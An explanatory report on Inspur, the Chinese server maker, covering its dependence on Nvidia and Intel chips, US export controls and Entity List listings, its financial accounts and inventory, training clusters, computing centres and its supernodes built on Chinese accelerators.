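# Inspur's role in China's AI compute supply chain and its dependence on foreign chips

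## Inspur's place between chip makers and AI developers

Inspur is a Chinese technology group based in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province. Its main business is making servers, the computers used in data centres, and in 2024 it ranked first in China and second in the world among server makers. AI servers are a growing part of that business. Each one combines one or two CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the machine and feed it data, with several accelerators, the chips that do most of an AI model's arithmetic. The best-known accelerators are GPUs from the American company Nvidia, and Intel, also American, has long been a major supplier of CPUs. Inspur buys both kinds of chip rather than making them, builds servers around them, and sells the servers to the companies that train and run China's AI models. Its purchases are therefore a useful but partial measure of how much those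 companies depend on foreign chips.

A typical server contains one or more processors, a motherboard, memory, storage, power supplies and network interfaces, according to the definition from the market-research firm IDC in *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). A server maker buys the processors, the memory and most of the network parts. Its own engineering starts with the board, which has to carry power and very fast signals between chips from different suppliers. It also engineers the cooling, which limits how many accelerators fit in a rack. Inspur's listed server company, IEIT Systems, opened a data centre in 2025 where the limit is 50 kilowatts for an air-cooled rack and 130 kilowatts for a liquid-cooled one, according to its annual report, *2025 年年度报告* (2026). The links between accelerators matter as much as cooling, because a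 large model runs on many chips at once. A rack or group of racks linked closely enough to work as one large machine is called a supernode. Finally, the maker writes the low-level control software, tests the assembled machine and delivers it.

How much of a server Inspur designs depends on the chip. Nvidia often sells its fastest GPUs in groups of eight, already mounted and linked on a board, and the server maker designs only what goes around it. With domestic accelerators (those designed by Chinese companies, wherever they are made), Inspur may do more of the linking itself. Inspur also helped write a 2025 specification for a common CPU board module, which lets one server design take either x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD sell, or Arm processors. This makes it cheaper to change CPU suppliers but doesn't ensure that the new supplier has chips to sell.

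As an assembler, IEIT Systems keeps little of what customers pay for its servers. In 2025 it had revenue of 164.8 billion yuan (about $23 billion), 93.8% of it from servers, on which its gross margin was 4.5%. Revenue rose by 43% while the number of units sold rose by only 4%, so average revenue per unit rose by well over a third. A shift towards AI servers or higher memory prices could explain the increase, but the accounts do not separate the two. Servers with GPUs are much more expensive than those without accelerators. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) gives IDC's worldwide average prices for the second quarter of 2026 as about $170,200 with GPUs and nearly $13,000 without accelerators.

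### Three companies and their customers

The name Inspur covers several legal entities, which US law has treated differently at different times. Inspur Group, based in Jinan, is the parent company. Its server company, Inspur Information, is listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Inspur Information's full name is Inspur Electronic Information Industry, and it now calls itself IEIT Systems in English. Aivres, formerly Inspur Systems, is a server maker in California. Inspur reportedly held about a third of it in 2025.

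IEIT Systems, the listed company, and its parent both insist that they are separate. IEIT Systems states that it keeps its staff, assets, offices, finances and business apart from those of the parent, its controlling shareholder, and does not depend on it. But the two still had the same corporate address in early March 2023, days after the US government blacklisted the parent, as Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters pointed out that month. On 28 March 2023, IEIT Systems' shareholders approved moving its registered office to another street in Jinan. The annual report records the change but gives no reason for it.

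Inspur sells to the large Chinese internet companies and the state telecom operators. The trade site Data Center Dynamics named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile as customers in 2023, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is another big buyer. Inspur also sells to computing centres (*zhisuan zhongxin*), which are data centres for AI work that sell or allot computing power and are often backed by a local government. Five customers accounted for 71% of Inspur Information's sales in 2025 and the largest alone for 39%, but the company identifies them only by number.

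Inspur's market position has slipped, at least on the latest count. When the United States added its parent company to a trade blacklist in March 2023, IDC's most recent figures ranked Inspur as the world's third-largest server supplier, and Chinese analysts credited it with more than half of China's AI servers, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*. In the last quarter of 2025 it still shared third place with Lenovo, with 4.1% of world server revenue, as Seminara and Fernandez reported. By the second quarter of 2026 it was fifth, with 2.4%. Its server revenue had fallen by 8.1% in a year, to $4.0 billion, while the world market grew by 52% and the Chinese market by 43%, to $26.4 billion. Even if Inspur had sold all its servers in China, it would have had about 15% of Chinese server revenue, compared with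 at most 24% a year earlier. These figures from Stolarski and colleagues cover all types of server and don't rank vendors by AI servers alone, so they neither confirm nor refute the earlier claim that Inspur supplied more than half of China's AI servers, but they make it unsafe to repeat that claim as current.

### Controls on chips

Inspur's suppliers have to comply with two kinds of US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricts AI chip sales to all buyers in China based on the chips' performance. It also restricts sales to particular organisations, whatever the chip.

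The performance rules mainly use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limits have changed several times.

- October 2022: BIS issued its first general rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. A chip fell under the rule if both its arithmetic and its connection to other chips were fast enough, and Nvidia's A100 and H100 were over both limits. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800.
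- November 2023: a second rule, in force from the 17th, changed the parameters, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Connection speed no longer offered a way out, and the A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia brought out the H20, with a TPP of only about 2,400 but fast memory, which suits it to running models more than to training them. From the same month a Chinese-headquartered company has needed a licence for controlled chips even at its sites outside China, a point that BIS restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.
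- April 2025: the US government told Nvidia that the H20 too needed a licence. In July it reversed course and said it would grant them.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25% fee, as a legal commentary on JD Supra recounts.
- January 2026: BIS put the policy into law. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American buyers will not wait longer as a result and that China and Macau will receive no more than half as many units as US customers. An American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. For faster chips BIS still presumes that it will refuse.
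- November 2026: a rule in force since the 19th deals with remote use, in which a Chinese company runs models over the internet on chips that stay in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies a significant volume of computing power, and for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), which works out at about 760 H200s.

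US export licences have not given Chinese buyers a steady supply of Nvidia chips. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), published in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, reported that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July 2026, although more buyers had licences. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in its third quarter. It had stopped shipping them by 18 November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

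### Controls on named buyers

Washington's first actions against Inspur did not stop it from buying chips. In June 2020, the Defense Department put the company on a list of 20 Chinese companies with alleged links to the military. The list carried no sanctions, and Intel paused shipments only briefly. The following year, President Biden barred Americans from investing in Inspur, Data Center Dynamics reported.

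BIS went further on 2 March 2023, when it added Inspur Group to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send listed organisations any goods covered by US export rules. BIS alleged that the group had acquired American goods in support of China's military modernisation. Shares in the server company fell by 10%. Inspur told Data Center Dynamics only that it was evaluating the sanctions, and it did not answer Reuters.

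But BIS had listed the parent company, while its subsidiary Inspur Information built most of the servers. At the time, a listing did not automatically extend to subsidiaries. (BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to cover majority-owned affiliates, then suspended it until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).) Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers spent the days after the announcement trying to work out whether they could keep selling to Inspur Information. Reuters' *Nvidia, AMD grapple with latest US curbs on China's Inspur* reports that investors questioned executives of both companies at a conference on 6 March, and that AMD said it was seeking clarification. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that shipments to related entities were a "red flag" because the goods might pass to the listed parent, and that the department was reviewing the entry. Suppliers could read this as a warning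 either to check carefully or to stop selling. Two years later, Reuters could not immediately determine whether the American companies had continued to do business with the subsidiaries, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units*.

On 25 March 2025 BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List: Inspur Information, its Beijing and Hong Kong namesakes, a second Hong Kong electronics company, Inspur Software and Inspur Taiwan. They were among the 80 additions announced that day in BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). The legal text, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), lists them for contributing to "Inspur's development of supercomputers for military end use", in particular by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for supercomputer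 projects of the Chinese government or military. It gives no evidence and names no particular machine, so outsiders cannot test the charge from the notice.

Every item subject to US export rules needs a licence, including parts far too slow for the chip rules to cover, and BIS reviews applications under a "policy of denial". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute named in the same notice, faces a "presumption of denial", which leaves applicants some formal room to argue for approval.

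The six entries also carry footnote 4. Ordinarily, a product made outside the United States can fall outside American export rules if it contains little American material. Footnote 4 applies the rules to such a product when two conditions are met. First, the product must be the direct result of certain US technology or software, or of a plant whose essential equipment is the direct result of such technology or software. Second, the supplier must know that the listed company is a party to the deal or that the product will go into something the company makes or orders. Since nearly all advanced chip factories use American tools, the footnote covers a GPU that a Taiwanese factory makes for Nvidia. It can also cover a Chinese-designed accelerator made abroad.

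China's foreign ministry condemned the listings, and the embassy in Washington accused the United States of using military issues as a pretext. Inspur Group did not immediately respond to Reuters. In its annual report for 2025, published in April 2026, IEIT Systems described a risk that "some countries" would raise tariffs and restrict trade, and said it would respond by diversifying its supply chain. It did not name the United States or the Entity List in its discussion of risks. The company's revenue fell from 46.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to 33.3 billion in the second, then recovered to 44.1 billion by the fourth. But the licence requirement for the H20 followed the listing within weeks, so their effects cannot be separated using quarterly totals.

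BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 exports requires exporters to certify, among other things, that no end-user control prohibits the transaction. Inspur Information has been subject to such a control since March 2025 through the Entity List, whose licence requirements apply whenever a listed company is a party to a transaction. On a plain reading, Alibaba or Tencent might therefore obtain a licence for H200s and still be unable to have Inspur build the servers.

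## Company accounts and supplier records: dependence on Nvidia and Intel

IEIT Systems, Inspur's listed server company, last named its main suppliers in its accounts for 2019. That year it bought 17.9 billion yuan of goods from Intel (37.5% of all its purchases) and 3.7 billion yuan from Nvidia (7.8%), according to its *2019 年年度报告* (2020). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quoted the Nvidia share as "nearly 8%" when Washington blacklisted the parent company in March 2023. The other three top-five suppliers were the disk-drive maker Seagate and two Hong Kong companies, and it is unclear from their names whose parts they sold. Chip makers also sell through distributors, so Nvidia's products made up at least 7.8% of purchases.

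Inspur still gives the share of each of its five largest suppliers, but identifies them by number instead of name. Chinascope's *China's Top Computer Server Manufacturer Suffered Major Profit Decline* (2023), which summarises a report by the Chinese news site Sina, therefore overstates the change when it says that Inspur has published nothing about its main suppliers since 2020.

| Share of purchases | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
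|---|---|---|---|
| Largest supplier | 37.5% (Intel) | 25.8% | 33.1% |
| Second | 7.8% (Nvidia) | 23.5% | 26.6% |
| Third | 5.4% | 22.4% | 6.6% |
| Fourth | 5.3% (Seagate) | 6.9% | 4.1% |
| Fifth | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Top five together | 61.0% | 83.2% | 74.0% |

In 2024 three unnamed suppliers each sold IEIT Systems at least 28.9 billion yuan of goods, according to its *2024 年年度报告* (2025). In 2025 only two suppliers sold it more than 10.7 billion yuan, so at least one of the three lost 63% or more of its sales to the company. Nvidia is an obvious candidate because of the H20 restriction in April 2025, but the supplier could equally be a memory maker or a distributor. The recorded sales of a supplier that merely began to invoice through a different company would also fall.

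A supplier's share of purchases is a poor measure of dependence because it doesn't show how much business the company would lose if that supplier stopped selling. In 2019 IEIT Systems made 5.3% of its purchases from Seagate and 7.8% from Nvidia, but Seagate was easier to replace because other firms made disk drives that fit the same servers. Customers who wanted Nvidia GPUs had usually written their software with Nvidia's own programming tools and would have had to rework it for another accelerator. Without the GPUs, IEIT Systems would have lost the sale of the whole server, including the processors, memory and drives it had bought from other suppliers.

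The 2019 share is also out of date. IEIT Systems sold 10% fewer units in 2025 than in 2019 but had more than three times the revenue, so the typical machine has become far more expensive, probably in large part because of accelerators. Over the same period, its gross margin on servers fell from 11.8% to 4.5%. Dependence on its chip suppliers may have contributed, since an assembler that can't choose between suppliers would have little power to bargain over prices. But the five largest customers' share of sales also rose from 31% to 71%, and buyers of that size can force margins down by themselves.

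### CPUs

In 2019 IEIT Systems spent nearly five times as much with Intel as with Nvidia, because every server needs a CPU and most had no accelerator. The company was China's largest seller of x86 servers, with 28.7% of the market against Huawei's 16.4%, according to IDC figures in CnTechPost's *Inspur, Huawei are the top two in China's X86 server market* (2020). Much of the Intel supply probably passed through Hong Kong. A subsidiary there, whose stated business was trading CPUs and other components, had revenue of 19.6 billion yuan in 2019, slightly more than the group spent with Intel. The subsidiary appears to be one of the two Hong Kong companies that BIS put on the Entity List in March 2025. The 2024 accounts no longer list any Hong Kong company among the main subsidiaries.

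Intel's brief halt to shipments in mid-2020 showed how quickly this supply could stop. At the 2019 rate, each week of such a halt held up about 340 million yuan of goods. IEIT Systems began 2020 with enough stock for a little over two months of sales, so it could get through a short interruption if the stock included the right processors, but not a permanent one.

CPUs are hard to replace because of the software that runs on them. A compiled program consists of instructions for one family of processor, so a program compiled for x86 won't run directly on an Arm chip. Its owner has to recompile it, which requires the source code, or run it through a translator, which makes it slower. A bank or a cloud company would have to do this for its operating system, databases and drivers, then test everything again. Switching from Intel to AMD avoids nearly all of that work, but AMD is also American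 and has to follow the same export rules.

Chinese CPUs differ in whether they can run software written for Intel's x86 chips. Hygon's can, because they use technology licensed from AMD. Huawei's Kunpeng and Phytium's chips use the Arm instruction set, and Loongson has developed its own. The common board module of 2025 does not make customers' software compatible with a different instruction set. Inspur companies sell machines with Chinese CPUs mainly to government bodies and state-owned firms, which Beijing has pressed to replace foreign equipment.

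In 2019, at least, analysts did not expect Chinese CPUs to displace Inspur's x86 business. That September, Huawei announced that it would eventually stop making complete Kunpeng servers, and it opened its server motherboard and operating system to other manufacturers. *鲲鹏生态走向开放，X86 体系看集中度提升* (Yang and Liu, 2019), a note for the broker CITIC Securities, concluded that x86 sales would become more concentrated in the short term and that Inspur would gain share.

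It is unclear how far Inspur has moved away from Intel since then. *As NVIDIA exports restricted, Inspur hits limit down*, an October 2023 article by Niu on the Chinese news site Jiemian, reported that Inspur's purchases from Intel fell by more than half in 2022. By then IEIT Systems had stopped naming its suppliers and listed them by number, so the figure is presumably based on the assumption that the largest was still Intel. The accounts also don't break down sales by CPU type. Resellers were still advertising Inspur servers with Intel's Xeon processors in December 2026, but the advertisements don't show how many machines the sellers had or how they obtained the chips.

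### American suppliers after the 2023 listing

After the blacklisting of Inspur Group in March 2023, Nvidia initially prepared to do business without it. An Nvidia executive said the company would follow export controls closely and "look in terms of other partners to help us", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Is About to Lose Two Major HPC Partners in China*. Seven months later, however, Niu still described Inspur as one of Nvidia's largest distributors in China.

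In July 2023 Intel launched a version of its Gaudi2 accelerator for the Chinese market, with Inspur as a partner to build servers around it. The chip could train and run large language models. That same month Inspur warned that its first-half net profit would fall by 60–70%, and DigiTimes doubted whether the Intel chip would help.

Inspur blamed its poor results on a worldwide shortage of GPUs and related chips. Its server revenue for the half-year fell 29% from a year earlier, Chinascope reported. This is better evidence of dependence than any purchase share, because it comes from a period when supply failed. But it doesn't establish that export controls were the cause. As DigiTimes pointed out, Inspur did not say whether the shortage came from the blacklisting or from a general lack of chips, and AI companies everywhere were competing for Nvidia's GPUs in 2023. Revenue then rose 74% in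 2024, while Inspur's parent was still on the list.

In July 2024 DigiTimes reported that Nvidia was developing a flagship chip for China that would comply with US limits, and that Inspur would help launch and distribute it. The chip, provisionally called B20, belonged to Nvidia's then-new Blackwell generation. The report described a plan and is not evidence that any chips were delivered. Still, more than a year after the listing, Nvidia apparently regarded an Inspur company as a lawful route to Chinese customers. The listing of IEIT Systems itself in March 2025 removed the legal basis for using that route.

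### Did customers buy ahead of the H20 restriction?

IEIT Systems' revenue reached 46.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, 165% more than a year earlier. The company attributed the growth to higher demand, though customers who expected the April restriction on the H20 had good reason to order early.

If customers had brought their orders forward, sales should have dropped afterwards. They fell in the second quarter of 2025 but recovered to 40.5 billion yuan in the third (IEIT Systems, 2026). Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 24% lower than a year earlier (IEIT Systems, *Q1 Report for 2026*, 2026). That makes the early-2025 peak look unusual, although a broker's note, *存货支撑盈利改善，AI 算力驱动长期成长* (2026), attributed the fall to the timing of shipments.

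The 165% increase in revenue is also high in large part because it is measured from a weak quarter. Revenue was 17.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024 but had reached 41.1 billion by the third. Revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was only 14% above that third-quarter figure.

Purchases offer a more direct test. They roughly equal the cost of goods sold plus any increase in stock, and this estimate is within 1% of the totals implied by the supplier tables for both 2024 and 2025. By this estimate, the company bought about 50 billion yuan of goods in the first quarter of 2025, or 31% of the year's purchases. That is roughly 10 billion yuan more than if it had spread purchases evenly over the year, so it likely did some buying ahead. But first-quarter revenue was 29 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, and early orders can't explain why most of that increase lasted through the rest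 of 2025.

If IEIT Systems was stockpiling against new controls, it began well before 2025. Its inventory more than doubled during 2024, from 19.1 billion yuan to 40.6 billion, and the company cited this increase as the main reason its operating cash flow fell by 81%. Sales outside China rose from 9.5 billion yuan to 34.1 billion that year, accounting for half of its revenue growth. The 2025 report doesn't break down sales by region, so some of the jump in the first quarter could also have come from abroad.

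The H20 seems to have reduced sales later in 2025. IEIT Systems' revenue fell 1.4% year on year in the third quarter, after growing 36% in the second. *存货和合同负债彰显下游高景气* (Chen and Liu, 2025), a broker's note, attributes the fall mainly to the "backdoor" affair, in which the Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20. This is the brokers' judgement, not the company's. If it is right, trouble over a single Nvidia chip was enough to stop IEIT Systems' growth for a quarter.

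### The stock of September 2026

IEIT Systems had revenue of 129.3 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 7.2%, according to the quarterly filing reported in Wen's *未延续第二季度599%增速* (2026). Its gross margin was 8.61%, according to *浪潮信息合同负债暴增295% 预收款蓄力业绩释放* (2026), from the financial site CFi. That implies gross profit of about 11.1 billion yuan and costs of 118.2 billion. At the end of September the company held inventory worth 118.7 billion yuan, equal to about nine months of sales at cost. Customers had also paid 77.1 billion yuan in advance, equal to more than five months of revenue. CFi reports that inventory had grown 155% and prepayments 295% since the start of the year. The opening balances implied by these rates exactly match the audited accounts for 2025.

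| End of | Stock (billion yuan) | Months of sales at cost | Customer prepayments (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 40.6 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| 2025 | 46.5 | 3.6 | 19.5 |
| June 2026 | 52.7 | 4.1 | 28.4 |
| September 2026 | 118.7 | 9.0 | 77.1 |

Nearly all of the increase came in a single quarter. CFi's *浪潮信息业绩符合预期 交付加速打开增长空间* (2026) reports that inventory grew 125% and prepayments 172% between June and September, and the June figures are calculated from those rates. By the same calculation as before, IEIT Systems bought about 107 billion yuan of goods in those three months, two-thirds as much as in all of 2025.

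Brokers expect most of this stock to ship soon. According to the notes CFi summarised, IEIT Systems assembles machines for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and is taking part in the first bulk deliveries of Chinese supernodes. CFi's *浪潮信息Q3利润环比下滑但盈利质量跃升* (2026) cites an expectation that large-scale deliveries will start in the fourth quarter. Customer prepayments fit this account well. They grew by 48.7 billion yuan during the quarter, equal to about three-quarters of the growth in stock, and customers don't usually pay in advance for parts a supplier is hoarding for itself. But the brokers were recommending the shares, and Wen noted that the company's filing gave no direct reason for the change in its results.

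Higher memory prices must explain some of the rise in Inspur's inventory, but they can't easily explain all of it. A company normally values inventory at what it paid, so a price increase affects only the value of parts bought afterward. The effect of higher prices is clearer in profits. The gross margin was 6.6% in the first quarter, an implied figure of about 10% in the second, and 8.4% in the third. Analysts cited by CFi attributed the second-quarter peak to inventory bought before prices rose. CFi's *浪潮信息三季度毛利率跃升 液冷全栈布局打开增长空间* (2026) attributes the third-quarter margin to supernodes and to customers accepting higher memory prices.

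Fear of shortages could also have led the company to buy more than it immediately needed. In its 2025 report, IEIT Systems warned that demand for AI had made some key materials scarce. Its *2026 年半年度业绩预告* (2026), issued in July, listed a stronger ability to secure supplies among the reasons for a forecast tripling of half-year profit. Shortages can explain such caution even without American export controls. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American server maker, had record orders in mid-2026 but couldn't turn them into revenue as fast as it wanted because memory and other key components were short, according to StatementDog's *惠普企業 (HPE) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A server that lacks one part can't ship, so its other parts stay in stock until that part arrives.

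Licensed Nvidia chips are unlikely to make up much of the new stock. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its third quarter were $2.4 billion, or about 17 billion yuan. Even if IEIT Systems had received every chip, that would account for only a quarter of the increase in stock. As a listed company, it would also have needed its own permission. The best explanation so far is orders awaiting delivery, made more expensive by memory prices. The full-year accounts should test this explanation. If the brokers are right, revenue will jump in the fourth quarter and stock will fall sharply, but if the company is mainly guarding against shortages, stock will stay high.

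## Machines built: training clusters, computing centres and Chinese chips

Inspur's accounts show how much it spent on purchases but not which chips went into which machines. The best-documented machine from before the US controls is the cluster on which Inspur trained Yuan 1.0, a Chinese language model with 245.7 billion parameters. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) report in *Yuan 1.0* that the cluster had 2,128 GPUs and ran steadily at 45% of its theoretical peak.

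The theoretical peak is the speed the GPUs would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. They actually spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other GPUs. Yuan 1.0 was far too big for one server, so the team split its 76 layers into 38 stages and ran each stage on a server with eight GPUs. Seven copies of this chain ran in parallel, using 2,128 GPUs in total (8 × 38 × 7). A server late in the chain sits idle until the first pieces of text reach it. The paper's formula for the ratio of this idle time to computing time is the number of stages minus one, divided by the number of pieces each chain handles per training step. With 480 pieces per step, the ratio was 37/480, or about 8%. Memory access and communication between GPUs probably account for most of the remaining loss. To limit it, the team preferred wide layers to many layers, because a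 wide layer does more arithmetic for each byte it sends.

The same paper makes it possible to estimate how long training took. A model like this needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. With 245.7 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, that comes to about 2.65 × 10²³ operations. Wu and colleagues give the number of GPUs in the cluster but not the model. If they were Nvidia A100s, which peak at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, training took about 10 days. If they were older V100s, which peak at 125 trillion, it took about 26 days. The team also recomputed some intermediate results to save memory, which adds about a third to the work. If the 45% figure includes that extra work, the estimates rise to 14 and 34 days. Inspur could still buy either chip freely in 2021.

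TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers, lists the chips in two other Inspur machines, both from 2020. One is at a university in Nanjing (listed as *Nanjing University*) and the other is at an unnamed laboratory in Guangzhou (listed as *Research Laboratory H*). Both combine Intel Xeon CPUs with Nvidia V100s. On the list's standard test, they reached 1.85 and 2.28 quadrillion operations a second respectively, 54% and 58% of their peaks. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which are common in scientific computing, but a V100 is about 16 times faster at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. The Guangzhou machine still ranked 466th in June 2024, so GPUs bought before the controls can count towards China's capacity for years afterwards.

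### Computing centres

Local governments and state-owned companies pay for many of China's computing centres. In Xiamen, for example, a district government's science and technology bureau developed one with the local branch of China Mobile, according to Fujian Government (2026). Inspur's website hosts a planning guide for such centres, *智能计算中心规划建设指南* (2020), by the State Information Center, a government research body. On 31 May 2021, Wuhan became the first Chinese city to open an AI computing centre, the state-run Global Times reported. The users are mostly organisations that can't afford their own cluster. Staff at one centre told China Daily (2022) that they hoped computing power would become a public resource like water or electricity, and the live-streaming company Douyu said the centre had shortened its training runs.

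The state telecom operators buy on a much larger scale. In April 2024 China Mobile invited bids for 7,994 AI training servers, then the largest single purchase of its kind in China, according to China Securities Journal's *运营商启动新一轮集采 AI服务器需求旺盛* (2024). With eight accelerators each, those servers would hold about 64,000 chips, 30 times as many as Yuan 1.0's cluster had.

Operators usually give a centre's capacity in petaflops (PFLOPS, 10¹⁵ operations per second) or exaflops (EFLOPS, 10¹⁸). This figure means little unless the length of the numbers is also given, because most AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Xiamen centre has over 2,200 PFLOPS, equivalent to about 2,200 Nvidia H200s if measured in 16-bit operations or about 1,100 if measured in 8-bit ones. The total includes "integrated" resources as well as those the centre built itself, so another owner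 could be counting some of the same chips.

Marketing figures can be far less reliable. Inspur's English website describes a computing-centre cluster with "million-level PFLOPS" at 16-bit precision. A million PFLOPS is 1,000 EFLOPS, more than four times the total the industry ministry reported for all of China at the end of 2023, so the unit or the translation must be wrong.

National totals have similar problems. A vice-minister said in 2024 that China had 230 EFLOPS of computing power at the end of 2023, including 70 for AI. The government's target for 2025 implied 105 EFLOPS for AI. But IDC expected AI capacity to reach 1,117 EFLOPS in 2027 after growing by 33.9% a year from 2022. That implies about 260 EFLOPS in 2022, nearly four times what the ministry reported for a year later. IDC and the ministry were probably counting operations at different precisions. Official totals are also estimates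 of equipment rather than records of use. The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, estimated general-purpose capacity from servers alone. A later edition, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put national capacity at 140 EFLOPS in 2021 and ranked China second in the world.

### Idle capacity

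It is unclear how much of this capacity is idle. Even CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) acknowledges that use varies widely between centres and that those led by local governments or state investors in particular need to deliver more value, though its preface doesn't quantify the problem.

In July 2026, Dong Longfei, a senior vice-president of the GPU designer Moore Threads, described the opposite problem, a shortage of computing power, as Yang reported in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场* (2026). Dong had an interest in saying so because his company sells GPUs, but a shortage can exist alongside idle centres. CAICT estimates that pre-training a large general model takes a cluster of about 10,000 accelerators, while a centre rated at a few hundred PFLOPS is suitable for training small models, adapting existing ones or running them. A city can therefore have spare capacity that a company needing a large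 training cluster can't use.

Sugon, a server maker that competes with Inspur, opened a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators in Zhengzhou in 2026. People's Daily, in *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用* (2026), reported that it was fully loaded within its first week, running more than 150,000 separate jobs a day. Sugon's senior vice-president Li Bin told China Securities Journal (2026) that demand was real but that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. The largest complete pre-training runs on the cluster had used about 10,000.

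Headline totals of computing capacity count every installed chip at its peak speed, so they overstate the work that China's centres can do. A centre that is busy half the time, and runs at 45% of peak speed when busy, as Yuan 1.0's training did, delivers less than a quarter of its rated capacity. But American data centres also fall short of their peaks, so this shortfall alone doesn't show that China is behind.

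### Beijing's push for Chinese chips

US rules limit what Nvidia may sell to China, and since 2025 Beijing has also limited what Chinese companies may buy. In September 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told ByteDance, Baidu and other large technology companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip designed to comply with US controls. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, attributes this to unnamed *Financial Times* sources. Officials had already encouraged companies, especially those working closely with the government, to stop using Nvidia chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips.

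The policy left the market partly open, since Nvidia's licensed sales in 2026 required Chinese customers willing and able to take the chips. But those shipments had halted again by mid-November, so a Chinese buyer could not count on either government to let an Nvidia order through.

Beijing's restrictions have an advantage for Inspur, because its server company's place on the Entity List matters much less in a project that accepts only Chinese accelerators. Inspur still has to get enough of those chips and compete with Huawei and Sugon, which sell complete systems of their own.

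### Inspur's supernodes

Inspur's main product for this market is the SD200, a supernode that DigiTimes reported on in August 2025. It links 64 Chinese GPUs and can hold a model with 4 trillion parameters, according to CFi's *浪潮信息CXL降本25%+超节点突破 AI算力高增可期* (2026). Running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, it produces a token every 4.77 milliseconds, or about 210 a second. The SD200 follows open standards for CPU and accelerator modules (Chen, *浪潮信息打造Agent基础设施核心底座 加速产业AI转型*, 2026), which should make it easier to fit chips from different suppliers. Inspur added an enterprise edition in July 2026.

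Inspur tends to describe its accelerators only as "domestic" or "local", but one supplier is publicly known. *From chips to systems* (Zhou and She, 2026) reports that Inspur and Kunlunxin, a chip company associated with Baidu, jointly developed the supernode that Inspur showed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The paper doesn't name the model, but the SD200 is the most likely candidate because Inspur had promoted it at another conference that month.

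The SD200 Ultra, announced on 21 September 2026, has 128 Chinese accelerators, 8 terabytes of accelerator memory and 64 terabytes of ordinary memory. A signal takes as little as 0.69 microseconds to pass between chips. All the accelerators share one set of memory addresses, so each can read data held by another without a CPU copying it first. The machine runs Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at 5.85 milliseconds per token, or about 170 tokens a second for one user. These figures come from *硅谷扔出“巨内核”，中国团队祭出“超级算子”* (Li Shuiqing, 2026), an enthusiastic article that repeats Inspur's claims and doesn't name the chip supplier.

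The HC2000, from the same week, is designed to serve many users cheaply rather than one user quickly. Inspur's announcement on PR Newswire describes liquid-cooled racks, a fast connection called DirectCom 2.0 and software that assigns each part of the work to a suitable chip. For example, reading a user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer depends more on memory speed, so different chips can do the two jobs. This design suits a company that has to use whichever Chinese accelerators it can get. Inspur claims that the HC2000 produces ten times as many tokens for the same investment. Li Shuiqing repeats the claim without saying what Inspur compared the machine with, and gives no chip count, memory size or measured speed.

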